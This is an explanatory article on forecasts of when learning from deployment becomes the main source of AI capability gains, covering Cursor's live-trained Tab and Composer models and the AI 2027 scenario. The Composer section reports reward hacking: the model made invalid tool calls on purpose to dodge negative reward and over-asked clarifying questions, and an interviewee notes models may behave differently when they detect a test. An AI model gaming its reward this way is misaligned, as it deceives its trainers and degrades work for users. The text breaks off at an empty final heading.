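# Forecasts of when learning from deployment becomes the main driver of AI capability

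## What learning from deployment means and what is being forecast

Learning from deployment means updating an AI model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with experience from the model's real use. Most models in 2026 do not learn this way. Suppose a video channel gives a new human editor and an AI agent (a language model that can use software and work through a task in many steps) the same work for six months. By the end, the editor knows which clips hold the audience, what the owner always cuts and why last spring's format flopped. The agent's weights are the same as on the first day, so all it has kept from the work is whatever files somebody saved for it, perhaps a page of style rules and some old transcripts.

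The video editor example comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He also described a smaller version of the same loss. When he drafted an essay with a language model passage by passage, its suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs, then improved once he showed it his own rewrites. The model lost everything it had learned about his style when the session ended.

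Many forecasters expect models to start keeping such experience, and some expect this to become the main way models improve. Their dates run from 2026 to the 2030s and beyond. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some probably comes from forecasters using the same term for different events.

### How developers make a model today

Training begins with pretraining. The model's weights start out random. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. Repeating this over trillions of words gives the model its general knowledge.

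Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, and training makes the actions that led to a reward more likely. Most of these tasks are RL environments, which are artificial exercises with automatic scoring. Patel gives a typical example in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A developer removes a feature from a software project and has a thousand copies of the model try to restore it, each in its own copy of the project. Tests show which attempts worked.

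After the company releases the model, its weights stay fixed, so a user who praises an answer in a chat does not change them. When a chatbot seems to remember a user, it is looking up notes in a separate database. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares the chatbot to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Fixed weights also protect against malicious users, who could easily corrupt a model that absorbed every user's feedback.

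The case for learning from deployment starts with tasks that RL environments leave out, such as winning a court case or an election, which nobody can rerun a thousand times from the same starting point to find out which move was decisive. Patel adds that serving users already takes 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's computing power and shows where the model fails in real organisations, but that laboratories use none of this information to update the weights.

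### What a model can learn with fixed weights

A released model still adapts to information in the current session without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Researchers first showed this working broadly in large language models in 2020. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example. An agent must answer 40 questions about a database whose labels are deliberately obscure. For example, a column called "vrf" marks verified reviews, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent gets up to 15 exploratory queries per question. If it keeps the earlier questions in its context, it can work out the conventions once and then answer with far fewer queries.

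The context can hold only a finite amount of text, though, and when it fills up, the software around the model has to shorten it, typically into a summary. Patel found that a coding agent would undo an optimisation they had worked out together because the summary had left out the reason for it. He also doubts that text can carry every skill. He compares the process to a line of saxophone students who each play once, write advice for the next student and leave, and he argues that the last student still cannot play, however good the advice becomes.

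Putting experience into the weights avoids those limits but is held back by low sample efficiency, which is how much a learner improves per example or per hour of experience. A person may need one correction to learn that the owner hates jump cuts, while a model may need weight updates on many similar examples before its behaviour changes reliably. Part of the reason is that training stores far less information per token (a word or piece of a word) than the context does. Patel calculates that in Meta's Llama 3 70B, each token in the context adds 320 kilobytes to the model's working memory, while training leaves about 0.075 bits per token in the weights, a ratio of about 35 million to one. The context can therefore preserve a single remark in full, but each added remark takes up more memory.

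Whether an AI has reached "human-level sample efficiency" also depends on how one counts experience. Patel's example is EfficientZero, a game-playing program that would probably beat a novice human after each had spent two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game. However, EfficientZero plays dozens of simulated games for every step in the real game, so it uses a lot of computation to learn from little real experience. Forecasters should specify whether they mean efficiency with real experience or with computation.

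A further obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a model learns something new. Researchers described it in 1989, when they found that successive updates to shared weights could overwrite what a network already knew. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) — 

a comparison of eight learning methods on one small model — has a clear case. The model learned to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. With one method its finance accuracy rose by almost 40 per cent during the finance stage, and then fell nearly all the way back once the biology stage began. The usual measure takes accuracy on each earlier task at the end, subtracts accuracy just after the model learned that task, and averages the differences. A negative average means forgetting.

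The method in that example changed only the model's instructions, not its weights, so a model can forget even when its experience is kept as text. Updating the weights does not always cause forgetting. One method trained the model while holding it close to its earlier behaviour, and all three scores finished at or above their starting level. But frequent updates remain hard. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) calls retraining after every session prohibitively expensive, and notes that training on a handful of recent interactions erodes general abilities.

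### Three events that forecasts often merge

People use "continual learning" for nearly all of this. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on professional work, offers a formula that helps to separate the meanings:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the agent stores outside them (notes, saved procedures), e for the experience available, and U for the procedure that turns experience into an update. An agent can learn by changing θ, s or both. In his essay on learning on the job, Patel counts only changes to θ as continual learning, while other researchers also count lasting changes to s. So two people can agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it learns continually.

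Forecasts become easier to compare once they refer to one of these events:

- Event A: developers regularly update a general model's weights with experience from its use.
- Event B: an agent learns a particular job as well and as fast as a person would.
- Event C: experience from deployment becomes the main driver of capability, the source of more than half of what models gain over a stated period.

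Event A can happen without B. In a comment on Dwarkesh Podcast's 2025 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, described such a stage, in which a developer trains the model on new data every week, and later every day, with a growing share of that data coming from real work. The weights would change constantly, but the model might still need thousands of examples to learn something an employee grasps from one. It would make fewer of the mistakes that many users run into but still handle the habits of any one office poorly.

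Event B could also happen through context alone, with no weight updates from use. Patel presents the argument for this before disputing it. If an employee needs six months to become useful, and a context window can eventually hold six months of work, the agent can learn the job within the session.

Some evidence suggests that keeping past experience in context can provide much of the gain from learning during deployment. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a small model 109 tasks in four settings, such as one code repository or one database, and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. With no memory of earlier tasks, it succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time. Keeping earlier attempts in context raised this to 49.4 per cent, and adding RL updates to the weights raised it to 51.6 per cent. With earlier attempts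 in context, however, the agent often skipped checks that the current task needed, and the weight updates helped to restore them.

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports a similar result with written rules. Its agent handled simulated bank customers and wrote down a lesson after each conversation for later use. When the agent was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. This rose to 2.6 times when it was shown the correct solution after a failure. The second figure overstates the method's benefit, because the agent attempted the same tasks four times, so on later attempts it had already seen the answers to those it had failed. The researchers work for the company whose memory system they tested.

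Neither experiment comes close to six months in a job. On *Continual Learning Exam*, where each of 120 tasks has five levels and an agent must pass one to reach the next, the best system with fixed weights passed 47.7 per cent of levels and finished all five in 23.3 per cent of tasks. Those figures reflect both weak learning and the difficulty of the tasks, since an agent that fails the first level has no chance to show what it could have learned. In-context learning is also not always better than updating the weights. On a single adversarial task, *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found that weight updates carried over better to later cases and caused less forgetting.

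Event C requires some form of weight update from use, but it does not require event B. A company with hundreds of millions of users could make up for poor sample efficiency with the volume of data, so its model could gain most of its new ability from deployment even if it learned any single job far more slowly than a person.

### Defining the main driver

"Main driver" is vague until someone says what would have happened otherwise. Take two versions of the same model over the same period, with equal computing power. The developer trains one with deployment data and the other without it, spending the freed computing power on the best alternative, such as more RL environments. Then:

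deployment share = (gain with deployment data − gain without it) ÷ gain with deployment data

Event C holds when the share exceeds one half. Suppose a model gains 20 points on some broad measure of ability in a year with deployment data, and would have gained 12 without it. The share is 8 ÷ 20, or 40 per cent, so C does not hold. If the model would have gained only 8 points without the data, the share would be 12 ÷ 20, or 60 per cent, and C would hold.

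Asawa and colleagues run each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once from a fresh start, and call the difference in performance the gain. This keeps a model that was already strong from getting credit for learning. The deployment share applies the same idea on a larger scale, to the training of a whole model.

Equal computing power matters because training on deployment data uses computing power. If a model trained on user sessions also had twice the computing power, any improvement could not be attributed to the sessions. Both versions also need the same context length and memory tools, or the benefit of good notes would be mistaken for learning in the weights. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent gained 22.8 points with context and weight updates together and 20.6 with context alone, so adding weight updates to context accounted for about a tenth of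 the total gain.

The shares in this measure need not add up to 100 per cent, because an agent may need RL environments to become competent enough to do real work at all. Suppose the 20-point gain shrinks to 8 without deployment data and to 5 without RL environments. Deployment's share is then 60 per cent and the environments' share is 75 per cent. Event C would hold, even though training before release still mattered. Only a developer could run the versions with and without deployment data at full scale, so anyone outside has to estimate the result without it.

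### How fast the learning arrives, and who gets it

A forecast also needs to specify the delay between a session and the model update that uses it. If an accountant corrects a model's handling of a tax rule on Monday, under fast updating the model available on Wednesday has already trained on that correction. Under delayed updating, the developer stores the session, filters it with millions of others and uses it to train a model that comes out months later. Both are learning from deployment, and either could push the deployment share above one half, but only fast updating would let the accountant see the model improve during the same piece of work. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel has fast updating in mind, with a base model that changes every day based on millions of sessions.

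A forecast should also specify who benefits from the learning. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that learns from more than 400 million requests a day, according to Patel. It learns which suggested edits programmers accept, and every user shares the result. Customer-specific learning would instead give one company a model with knowledge of its own systems and people. Engram, a start-up profiled in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to put a team's knowledge directly into the model's weights, so that the model has the kind of knowledge an employee gains over several years at the company.

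Separate weights for each customer are expensive to run. Patel estimates that hardware serves a given set of weights efficiently only when it processes more than about 2,400 sequences of text at once. A large company might generate that much traffic, but an individual's private weights could run at a hundredth of that efficiency or less. His estimate assumes that learning requires a full copy of the weights. Small add-on layers over a shared model would cost far less, though Transformer reports that they suit small changes better than large new skills.

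Customer-specific learning also counts differently towards event C. If a law firm's copy of a model learns the firm's filing rules, the firm has a better assistant, but the general model does not improve. To improve the general model, the developer would have to merge into it what many such copies have learned, which Patel concedes may be technically harder than updating one customer's weights.

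## Cursor's coding models, which are retrained on users' responses

In 2025 and 2026 Cursor described two coding models that it retrained several times a day on users' responses. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code in response to a written request. Both are examples of event A within a single kind of work, programming. Cursor published these descriptions before SpaceX bought the company in August 2026. SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

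### How Tab learns from accepted and rejected suggestions

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next change. If the model's confidence is high enough, the editor displays the change as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab has to learn when to suggest nothing, because wrong suggestions are distracting and the code so far sometimes gives too little information to predict what the programmer will do.

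GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, used a separate filter to hold back bad suggestions (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). A small statistical model computed a score from 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15 per cent. Cursor instead changed Tab's weights so that the model would produce fewer bad suggestions.

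It did this with RL, and users' responses determined the reward. Jain gives a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, then:

expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance, −0.15 for one with a 10 per cent chance, and 0 for showing nothing. The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25 per cent. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, since it also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

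The model does not know p in advance, so training has to work from what users actually do. Cursor uses a policy gradient, a standard RL method for estimating which change to the weights would raise the average reward:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is Tab's action (a particular suggestion or none), and π(a | s, θ) is the probability that Tab takes that action when its weights are θ. R is the reward for the action, J is the average reward, E means the average over many cases, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights. For each action, the method finds the weight change that would make it more likely, multiplies that change by the reward, and averages the results. As a result, accepted suggestions become more likely and rejected ones less likely.

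Suppose Tab shows similar suggestions ten times and users accept one. The simplified rewards then total 0.75 − 9 × 0.25 = −1.5, so training makes such suggestions rarer. If users accept four, the total is 4 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, and training makes such suggestions more common. Showing nothing earns zero, but it becomes more likely as bad suggestions become less likely.

The formula works only if the actions come from the version of the model being updated, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh responses before updating it again. Jain reports that each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so a round covers at least 25 to 33 million requests if traffic is steady, although Tab shows a suggestion for only some of them.

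The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. So the main benefit was probably fewer unwanted suggestions rather than more correct predictions. Jain does not explain how Cursor ran the comparison.

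### Extending the method to an agent

By March 2026 Cursor was using the same approach for Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, argues that it is much easier for an RL environment to reproduce a programmer's computer than to reproduce the programmer. Real sessions avoid the errors of simulating a user. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, gave another reason in the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He said that a model can sometimes detect that it is in an artificial environment and behave differently there, for instance by using tricks to get a better reward.

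Each round of Composer's live training had five steps:

1. Users worked with the current version, and the editor recorded how they responded.
2. Cursor collected billions of tokens from these sessions and converted the responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculated a change to all the model's weights and applied it.
4. Cursor ran the new version through its tests, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of software engineering work, to check that it had not become worse.
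5. If the results were good, Cursor released the new version to users.

A round took about five hours. The weights of Composer 2 take up about a terabyte, but a training step leaves many of them unchanged. Cursor and its infrastructure supplier, Fireworks, therefore updated servers around the world by sending only the differences, which could be 20 times smaller. The transfer usually took less than a minute.

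Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives users different versions of a product. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better sign of usefulness than whether someone initially accepted it. But the first two gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Cursor may also have used similar measures to calculate the reward, which would make some improvement on them likely.

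### How Composer exploited its reward

RL can also strengthen behaviour that the developer did not intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's live training.

Agents read files and run commands by issuing instructions called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because a discarded example brought no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

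In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking too many. The rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor's staff had not noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

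Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of exploitation is a bigger risk in live training but is also less likely to go unchallenged. A model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score, whereas users who need working code will object. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. But both exploits arose because the reward failed to do this, and it was Cursor's monitoring that revealed the problem with the clarifying questions.

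Live training therefore still depends on a well-designed reward, and mistakes in the reward can affect customers before anyone corrects them. Outsiders cannot check Composer's reward for other weaknesses, because Cassano declined to describe it in his interview. A general assistant would probably be harder to protect from such mistakes, since its developer would need to judge success in many kinds of work.

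### Why live training comes last

Cursor trains Composer on live users' responses only in the final stage. It built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model with a trillion parameters, and continued its pretraining on large amounts of code. It then used RL on many simulated tasks to teach the model to reason and use tools. These stages had to come first because, as Cassano pointed out, people will not use a bad model, so it would get no feedback to learn from.

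He also called live training "pretty inefficient". Each update needs a large batch of responses from the current version, and the training chips sit idle while Cursor collects them. A simulated task is more informative because the model can attempt it 16 or 128 times from the same starting point. If 100 of 128 attempts succeed, the developer knows the task is fairly easy for the model and can compare the successful attempts with the failures. A real user normally provides one attempt, so a good result might reflect a good decision or an easy request. Failed live attempts also waste a customer's time, whereas failed simulations waste only computing power.

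Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks called live training the "cherry on top". Cassano hoped that it would one day contribute much more. However, longer tasks may make rapid updates harder. In March 2026 Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If an agent works alone for many hours, its developer must wait longer to learn whether the work was good. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result. Cassano was then trying to shorten the interval between updates, but expected to lengthen it again as tasks grew.

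It is also unclear how much of this learning survives from one model to the next. Kimi's developers confirmed that Composer 2 started from their model, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Composer 2 therefore did not directly receive the changes that live training had made to Composer 1.5's weights, although Cursor could have reused the recorded sessions. Cursor removed both versions from its documentation on 8 July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026).

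### What Cursor has done since

Later models have relied heavily on training before release. Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In a talk reported in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor said that users' ratings, comments and A/B tests helped the company choose what to test and which tasks to create for the next training run. A complaint can therefore influence the next model without becoming training data.

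Robinson also described a training method that helps identify which step in a long session went wrong. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, for example, the training system gives a copy of the model a reminder of the available tools, then trains the original to match the copy's predictions. This is a form of on-policy self-distillation, which trains a model to predict without some piece of context what it would have predicted with it. In principle, that context could be what a model learned during a customer's session instead of a reminder from the training system.

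In July 2026 Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model Cursor had built for more than software engineering. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers and agents worked together. This is delayed learning from deployment, applied to a broader model than Tab or Composer. But the training also included research papers, science tasks and RL environments, and Cursor did not report how much each contributed.

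Cursor has said little about its live training since March, though it may still be running it. Plushcap's *Cursor Blog*, a list of the company's posts, includes none from 21 April to 29 October 2026 with a title about online or real-time RL.

### How far this supports the forecasts

Cursor has shown that a company can update a model's weights every few hours using customers' responses, while they rely on the model, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Tab receives hundreds of millions of requests a day, all of which can train it towards the same objective, and users respond to a suggestion almost immediately. A model that helps to run court cases would have far fewer examples to learn from, and each case might take years to produce a result.

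The loops also do not tailor Composer to individual customers. If a programmer corrects Composer in the morning, a new version may be available that afternoon, but it will be trained on billions of tokens from many users and may not reflect that programmer's preference. Patel notes on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models that learn from deployment have so far learned the same thing across all their users. In March 2026 Cursor was still only exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

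There is also no evidence of event C. Cursor has not published the comparison needed to calculate the deployment share for either model. Deployment data may account for most of the improvement between the two versions of Tab, but the reported gain is in one narrow skill. For Composer, the small gains in the A/B test and Cassano's account of the earlier training both suggest a share well below one half.

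It is harder to say how unusual Cursor is. In October 2025, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* called Tab the first successful use of online RL to improve a production service. RLinf develops RL software and is independent of Cursor, but it made this judgement before Composer's live training began, and other companies could be retraining models on users' responses without publishing the details.

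## AI 2027 and its agent that never finishes training

Cursor retrains models that do one kind of work. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes a general model called Agent-2, whose developer updates its weights every day from January 2027. Agent-2 has no customers, and nearly all its training data comes from inside the company that builds it, so the scenario is not a clear forecast of learning from deployment.

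*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI automates programming in early 2027, then automates AI research, and surpasses the best humans at every intellectual task by the end of the year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work. Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked with him on all parts of it, Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

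AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* presented its story as "one of many possible futures". A note added to the web version in November 2025 explained that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year for AGI (human-level AI) and that their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true, because a forecaster can find 2027 likelier than any other single year and still think a later date more likely than not. Lifland gave more detail in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026. 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began in early 2024, but Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication. Lifland's own median for broadly superhuman AI was about 2031. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

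AI 2027 also expresses more confidence in its chapters up to the end of 2026, which rest mainly on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 onwards, AI speeds up AI research so much that, it says, events could plausibly move up to five times slower or faster than in the story. Agent-2's daily updates begin in January 2027, at the start of this less certain period.

### From frequent updates to continuous training

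In late 2025, OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1. AI 2027 says "finishes training" is already a misnomer by then, because the company frequently updates the model with more data or retrains part of it to fix a weakness. For example, if the model is much worse at obscure programming languages than at Python, OpenBrain generates artificial training data in those languages. It also builds lessons in using Slack, a messaging program, to help the model fit into office routines. Experience with users might reveal such weaknesses, but the company itself makes the data that fixes them.

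The January 2027 chapter of AI 2027 is titled "Agent-2 Never Finishes Learning". In it, OpenBrain now trains Agent-2 almost continuously with RL, and the model is "built to never really finish training". Each day the company replaces the weights with a version trained on data that the previous day's version generated.

By March, three huge data centres full of Agent-2 copies are producing artificial training data, and two more are updating the weights. Thousands of copies also work as researchers. They help to develop a more efficient way to learn from expensive solutions, called iterated distillation and amplification, which has two steps:

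1. Amplification: OpenBrain spends far more computing power than usual on a task. It lets the model think longer, use tools or consult other copies, and keeps only the best results.
2. Distillation: OpenBrain trains a new model to reach the same results quickly and cheaply.

The company then repeats both steps with the new model. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, learned in a similar way. It searched through possible moves to find better play than its network could manage unaided, and training then taught the network to play that well with less searching. The method depends on recognising the best results. That is fairly easy in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, and AI 2027 assumes that by 2027 models will also be good judges of more subjective work.

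The resulting model, Agent-3, also has a new kind of long-term memory, made of lists of numbers instead of written notes. If it worked, it might preserve details that a text summary leaves out. All agents working for the same person, company or profession can share these memories. This is the closest the scenario comes to customer-specific learning, though the memories are stored outside the model's weights and don't change them.

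In June, OpenBrain decides not to start any more giant training runs and relies on near-continuous RL instead. Its AI researchers are improving its algorithms ten times as fast as humans alone could, but its computing power is growing at the normal rate, which limits what the company can do.

Agent-4 arrives in September. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 of them at about 50 times human thinking speed. Its staff now use "Agent-4" to mean the whole collective rather than a single copy. OpenBrain also trains the collective as a group by giving virtual corporations of Agent-4 copies long, difficult tasks.

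Even Agent-4 learns inefficiently by human standards, and AI 2027 estimates that it uses computation about 4,000 times less efficiently than the human brain. Alexander wrote in a comment on his blog that data efficiency comes later, as a result of the rapid growth in AI's abilities. In this scenario, AI can take over AI research before it learns as efficiently as a person.

### Where Agent-2's training data comes from

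The January 2027 chapter lists three sources of training data. OpenBrain appears to put the most effort into synthetic data, which AI models generate and the company filters for quality. One way to filter is to have a model answer a question many times and keep only the answers that pass a check.

OpenBrain also pays people to record themselves solving long tasks. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues put the cost at about $4 billion a year, enough for 20,000 people working 2,000 hours each at $100 an hour. The recordings show how humans do real work, but OpenBrain commissions them rather than collecting them from customers' use of the model.

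The third source is a growing collection of RL environments, including video games, programming challenges and research tasks.

Customers contribute nothing to Agent-2's training, because OpenBrain keeps the model to itself. The company considers Agent-2 dangerous and wants to use it for AI research. AI 2027 adds that further training is still bringing such large gains that there is little reason to release a product. Only about 200 people at the company, 50 government officials and some Chinese spies know everything Agent-2 can do. OpenBrain has still not released it in May. In July the company releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3, to the public, but the chapter on its release does not mention training on users' sessions.

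The scenario therefore assumes continuous training but not event C, because the authors attribute Agent-2's gains to data that OpenBrain makes or buys.

Work on OpenBrain's own research could also count as deployment. If the data that each day's version generates includes records of that work, event A would hold in a narrow sense. But AI 2027 describes Agent-4's training as taking place "mostly in various simulations", with some real AI research tasks added. Even if all of the company's internal research counts as deployment, that description does not suggest that it provides most of the gain.

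Two months after AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo described a growing share of real-work data in a comment on Patel's essay. The chapter on Agent-2 does not mention this growth. He may have had it in mind all along, but a growing share can still be small, so his comment does not make the scenario a forecast of event C either.

### Kokotajlo's argument for the end of 2028

In the same comment, from June 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would learn on the job as flexibly as people do by the end of 2028. Patel had given the same odds for 2032. This is a forecast of event B, and Kokotajlo considered it their only serious disagreement. His argument has four steps:

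1. By about early 2028, AI can do all the programming at a leading AI company better than its best engineer, and do it faster and more cheaply. It does not need human-like learning for this.
2. Automated programming speeds up the search for better algorithms.
3. The faster search leads to AI that can do the rest of the research too, and progress accelerates again.
4. Research that would have produced flexible on-the-job learning in 2032 at the normal pace produces it later in 2028.

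Kokotajlo supported the first step with Patel's own forecast of a 50% chance that AI could do someone's taxes from start to finish by the end of 2028. He thought this task was about as hard as automating programming, though he conceded that the comparison might be a little too rough.

The scenario's own figures show how much acceleration the argument needs. In March 2027, automated programming makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 4 times as fast as it would be without AI. The multiplier is 10 in June and 25 in August. If each figure holds until the next one, the six months from March to August contain:

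3 × 4 + 2 × 10 + 1 × 25 = 57 months of progress

That is nearly five years, enough to bring a discovery forward from 2032 to 2028. But if the multiplier stayed at 4, the ten months from March to December would produce only 40 months of progress, less than the gap of about four years between early 2028 and 2032. Automated programming alone would probably not be enough, so the date depends on AI taking over the rest of the research.

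The forecast also leaves little room for delay. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that AI automates programming early enough in 2028, and that nobody finds the new learning method in another way before 2029. The remaining steps must then succeed with probability 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83 per cent. Lifland gave a reason in his interview why the figure might be that high. If AI automates programming soon, that would suggest that large gains in ability take less computing power and research than expected, so the later steps would probably be quick too.

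The scenario's weakest step is the one from automated programming to automated research. One reader on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, argued that strong engineers can already implement a well-specified research idea within hours but lack good ideas, so faster programming would help less than the scenario assumes. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly agree. In their scenario, "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running, remains difficult to train because results arrive slowly and there is little data to learn from.

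The argument looks circular because people develop research taste largely by learning on the job. AI would have to become a good researcher without the ability that its research is supposed to produce. Dwarkesh Patel raised this problem in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would solve what humans have failed to solve for most of a century.

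Another commenter on Patel's earlier essay suggested a way out of the circle, in which AI compensates for low sample efficiency by practising in a great many RL environments, with vast computing power and much more data than any human sees. The commenter expected AI to automate AI research before it learned as efficiently as the best humans. That makes Kokotajlo's order of events plausible but does not establish his date, and the commenter expected dramatic change only around 2032.

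Even with good ideas and an AI that writes code quickly, researchers may have to watch an agent for months to find out whether it keeps improving over six months in a job. Simulated jobs could shorten the wait, but only if they include the informal knowledge that makes real jobs hard to learn.

Early measurements of the second step were also modest. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, whose median estimate was that AI had doubled their programming speed. AI Futures Project took this to imply a much smaller gain for research as a whole, because experiments must still wait for computing power. Observer was more impressed by the trend. Its *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (April 2026) called the loop from better coding agents to faster research "structurally visible", citing a claim by the head of Anthropic's coding product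 that AI was writing nearly all of the company's code. But the share of code that AI writes does not show how much faster the research goes.

In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming was 2029, a year later than in his comment to Patel. If the rest of the argument stays the same, on-the-job learning would arrive around the end of 2029 or in 2030.

### Whether this training could produce Agent-2

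Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and carrying out experiments, and its research taste matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at OpenBrain. It triples the speed of the company's algorithmic progress. A LessWrong reader found the scenario believable up to roughly this point, but predicted that training a system the way Agent-2 is trained would not produce these abilities. The reader did not rule out that AI companies might be on course to automate their research by early 2027 by other means.

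The replies mostly addressed the reader's other doubts, about AI companies' revenue and the speed of research in 2026, and did not answer the doubt about Agent-2's training. One respondent defended the revenue forecast but guessed that AI would speed up algorithmic progress by about 25 per cent in early 2026, not the 50 per cent in the scenario.

Lifland's interview contains reasoning that the authors might have offered in reply. When they began writing, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, which require it to divide up a problem, notice its mistakes and change its approach when it gets stuck. Developers had done little training on such tasks, and he thought a few more orders of magnitude might be enough. On this view, Agent-2 needs much more practice of a kind that developers already know how to provide, rather than a new way of learning.

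Some later evidence supports him. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, estimates the length of programming task that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. By Lifland and his interviewer's recollection, that length rose from about 2 hours to about 14 in a year. Models made this progress without any known shift to learning mainly from deployment. Yet METR's tasks have clear goals, and an AI that completes a 14-hour programming task may still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running. The reader's objection is most convincing for research taste, where practice tasks are slow to score, and least convincing for programming.

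### How the authors graded their prediction

On 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. They judged that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, but that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. One of these was that developers would frequently update their models. They considered this correct because companies were releasing models more often, and because GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably all built by continuing to train the same base model, though they acknowledged that OpenAI had not confirmed the shared base.

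A reader gave the prediction only a B or B minus because it did not define "frequently". The reader had expected something closer to continual learning, with developers retraining a model every day or week on new material from the internet. Instead, people were still waiting for the next numbered model to finish training. AI Futures Project replied below the post that the scenario places continual learning in early 2027, so its absence in 2025 did not count against them.

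The reply is fair to the text, since daily updates begin only with Agent-2. But the reader was right that the prediction was easy to satisfy. A company updates its models frequently whether it releases a new version every few months or changes the weights every night, and it can do either without using customer data. The favourable grade is therefore not evidence for learning from deployment.

The slower pace would also delay Agent-2. The scenario places it 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that speed, it would take 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months, and arrive around December 2027. The authors expected a further delay because they thought growth in computing power and researcher numbers would slow. If no company has an Agent-2 in January 2027, that will fit their revised pace and be only weak evidence about whether the underlying account is right.

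### What is already visible in December 2026

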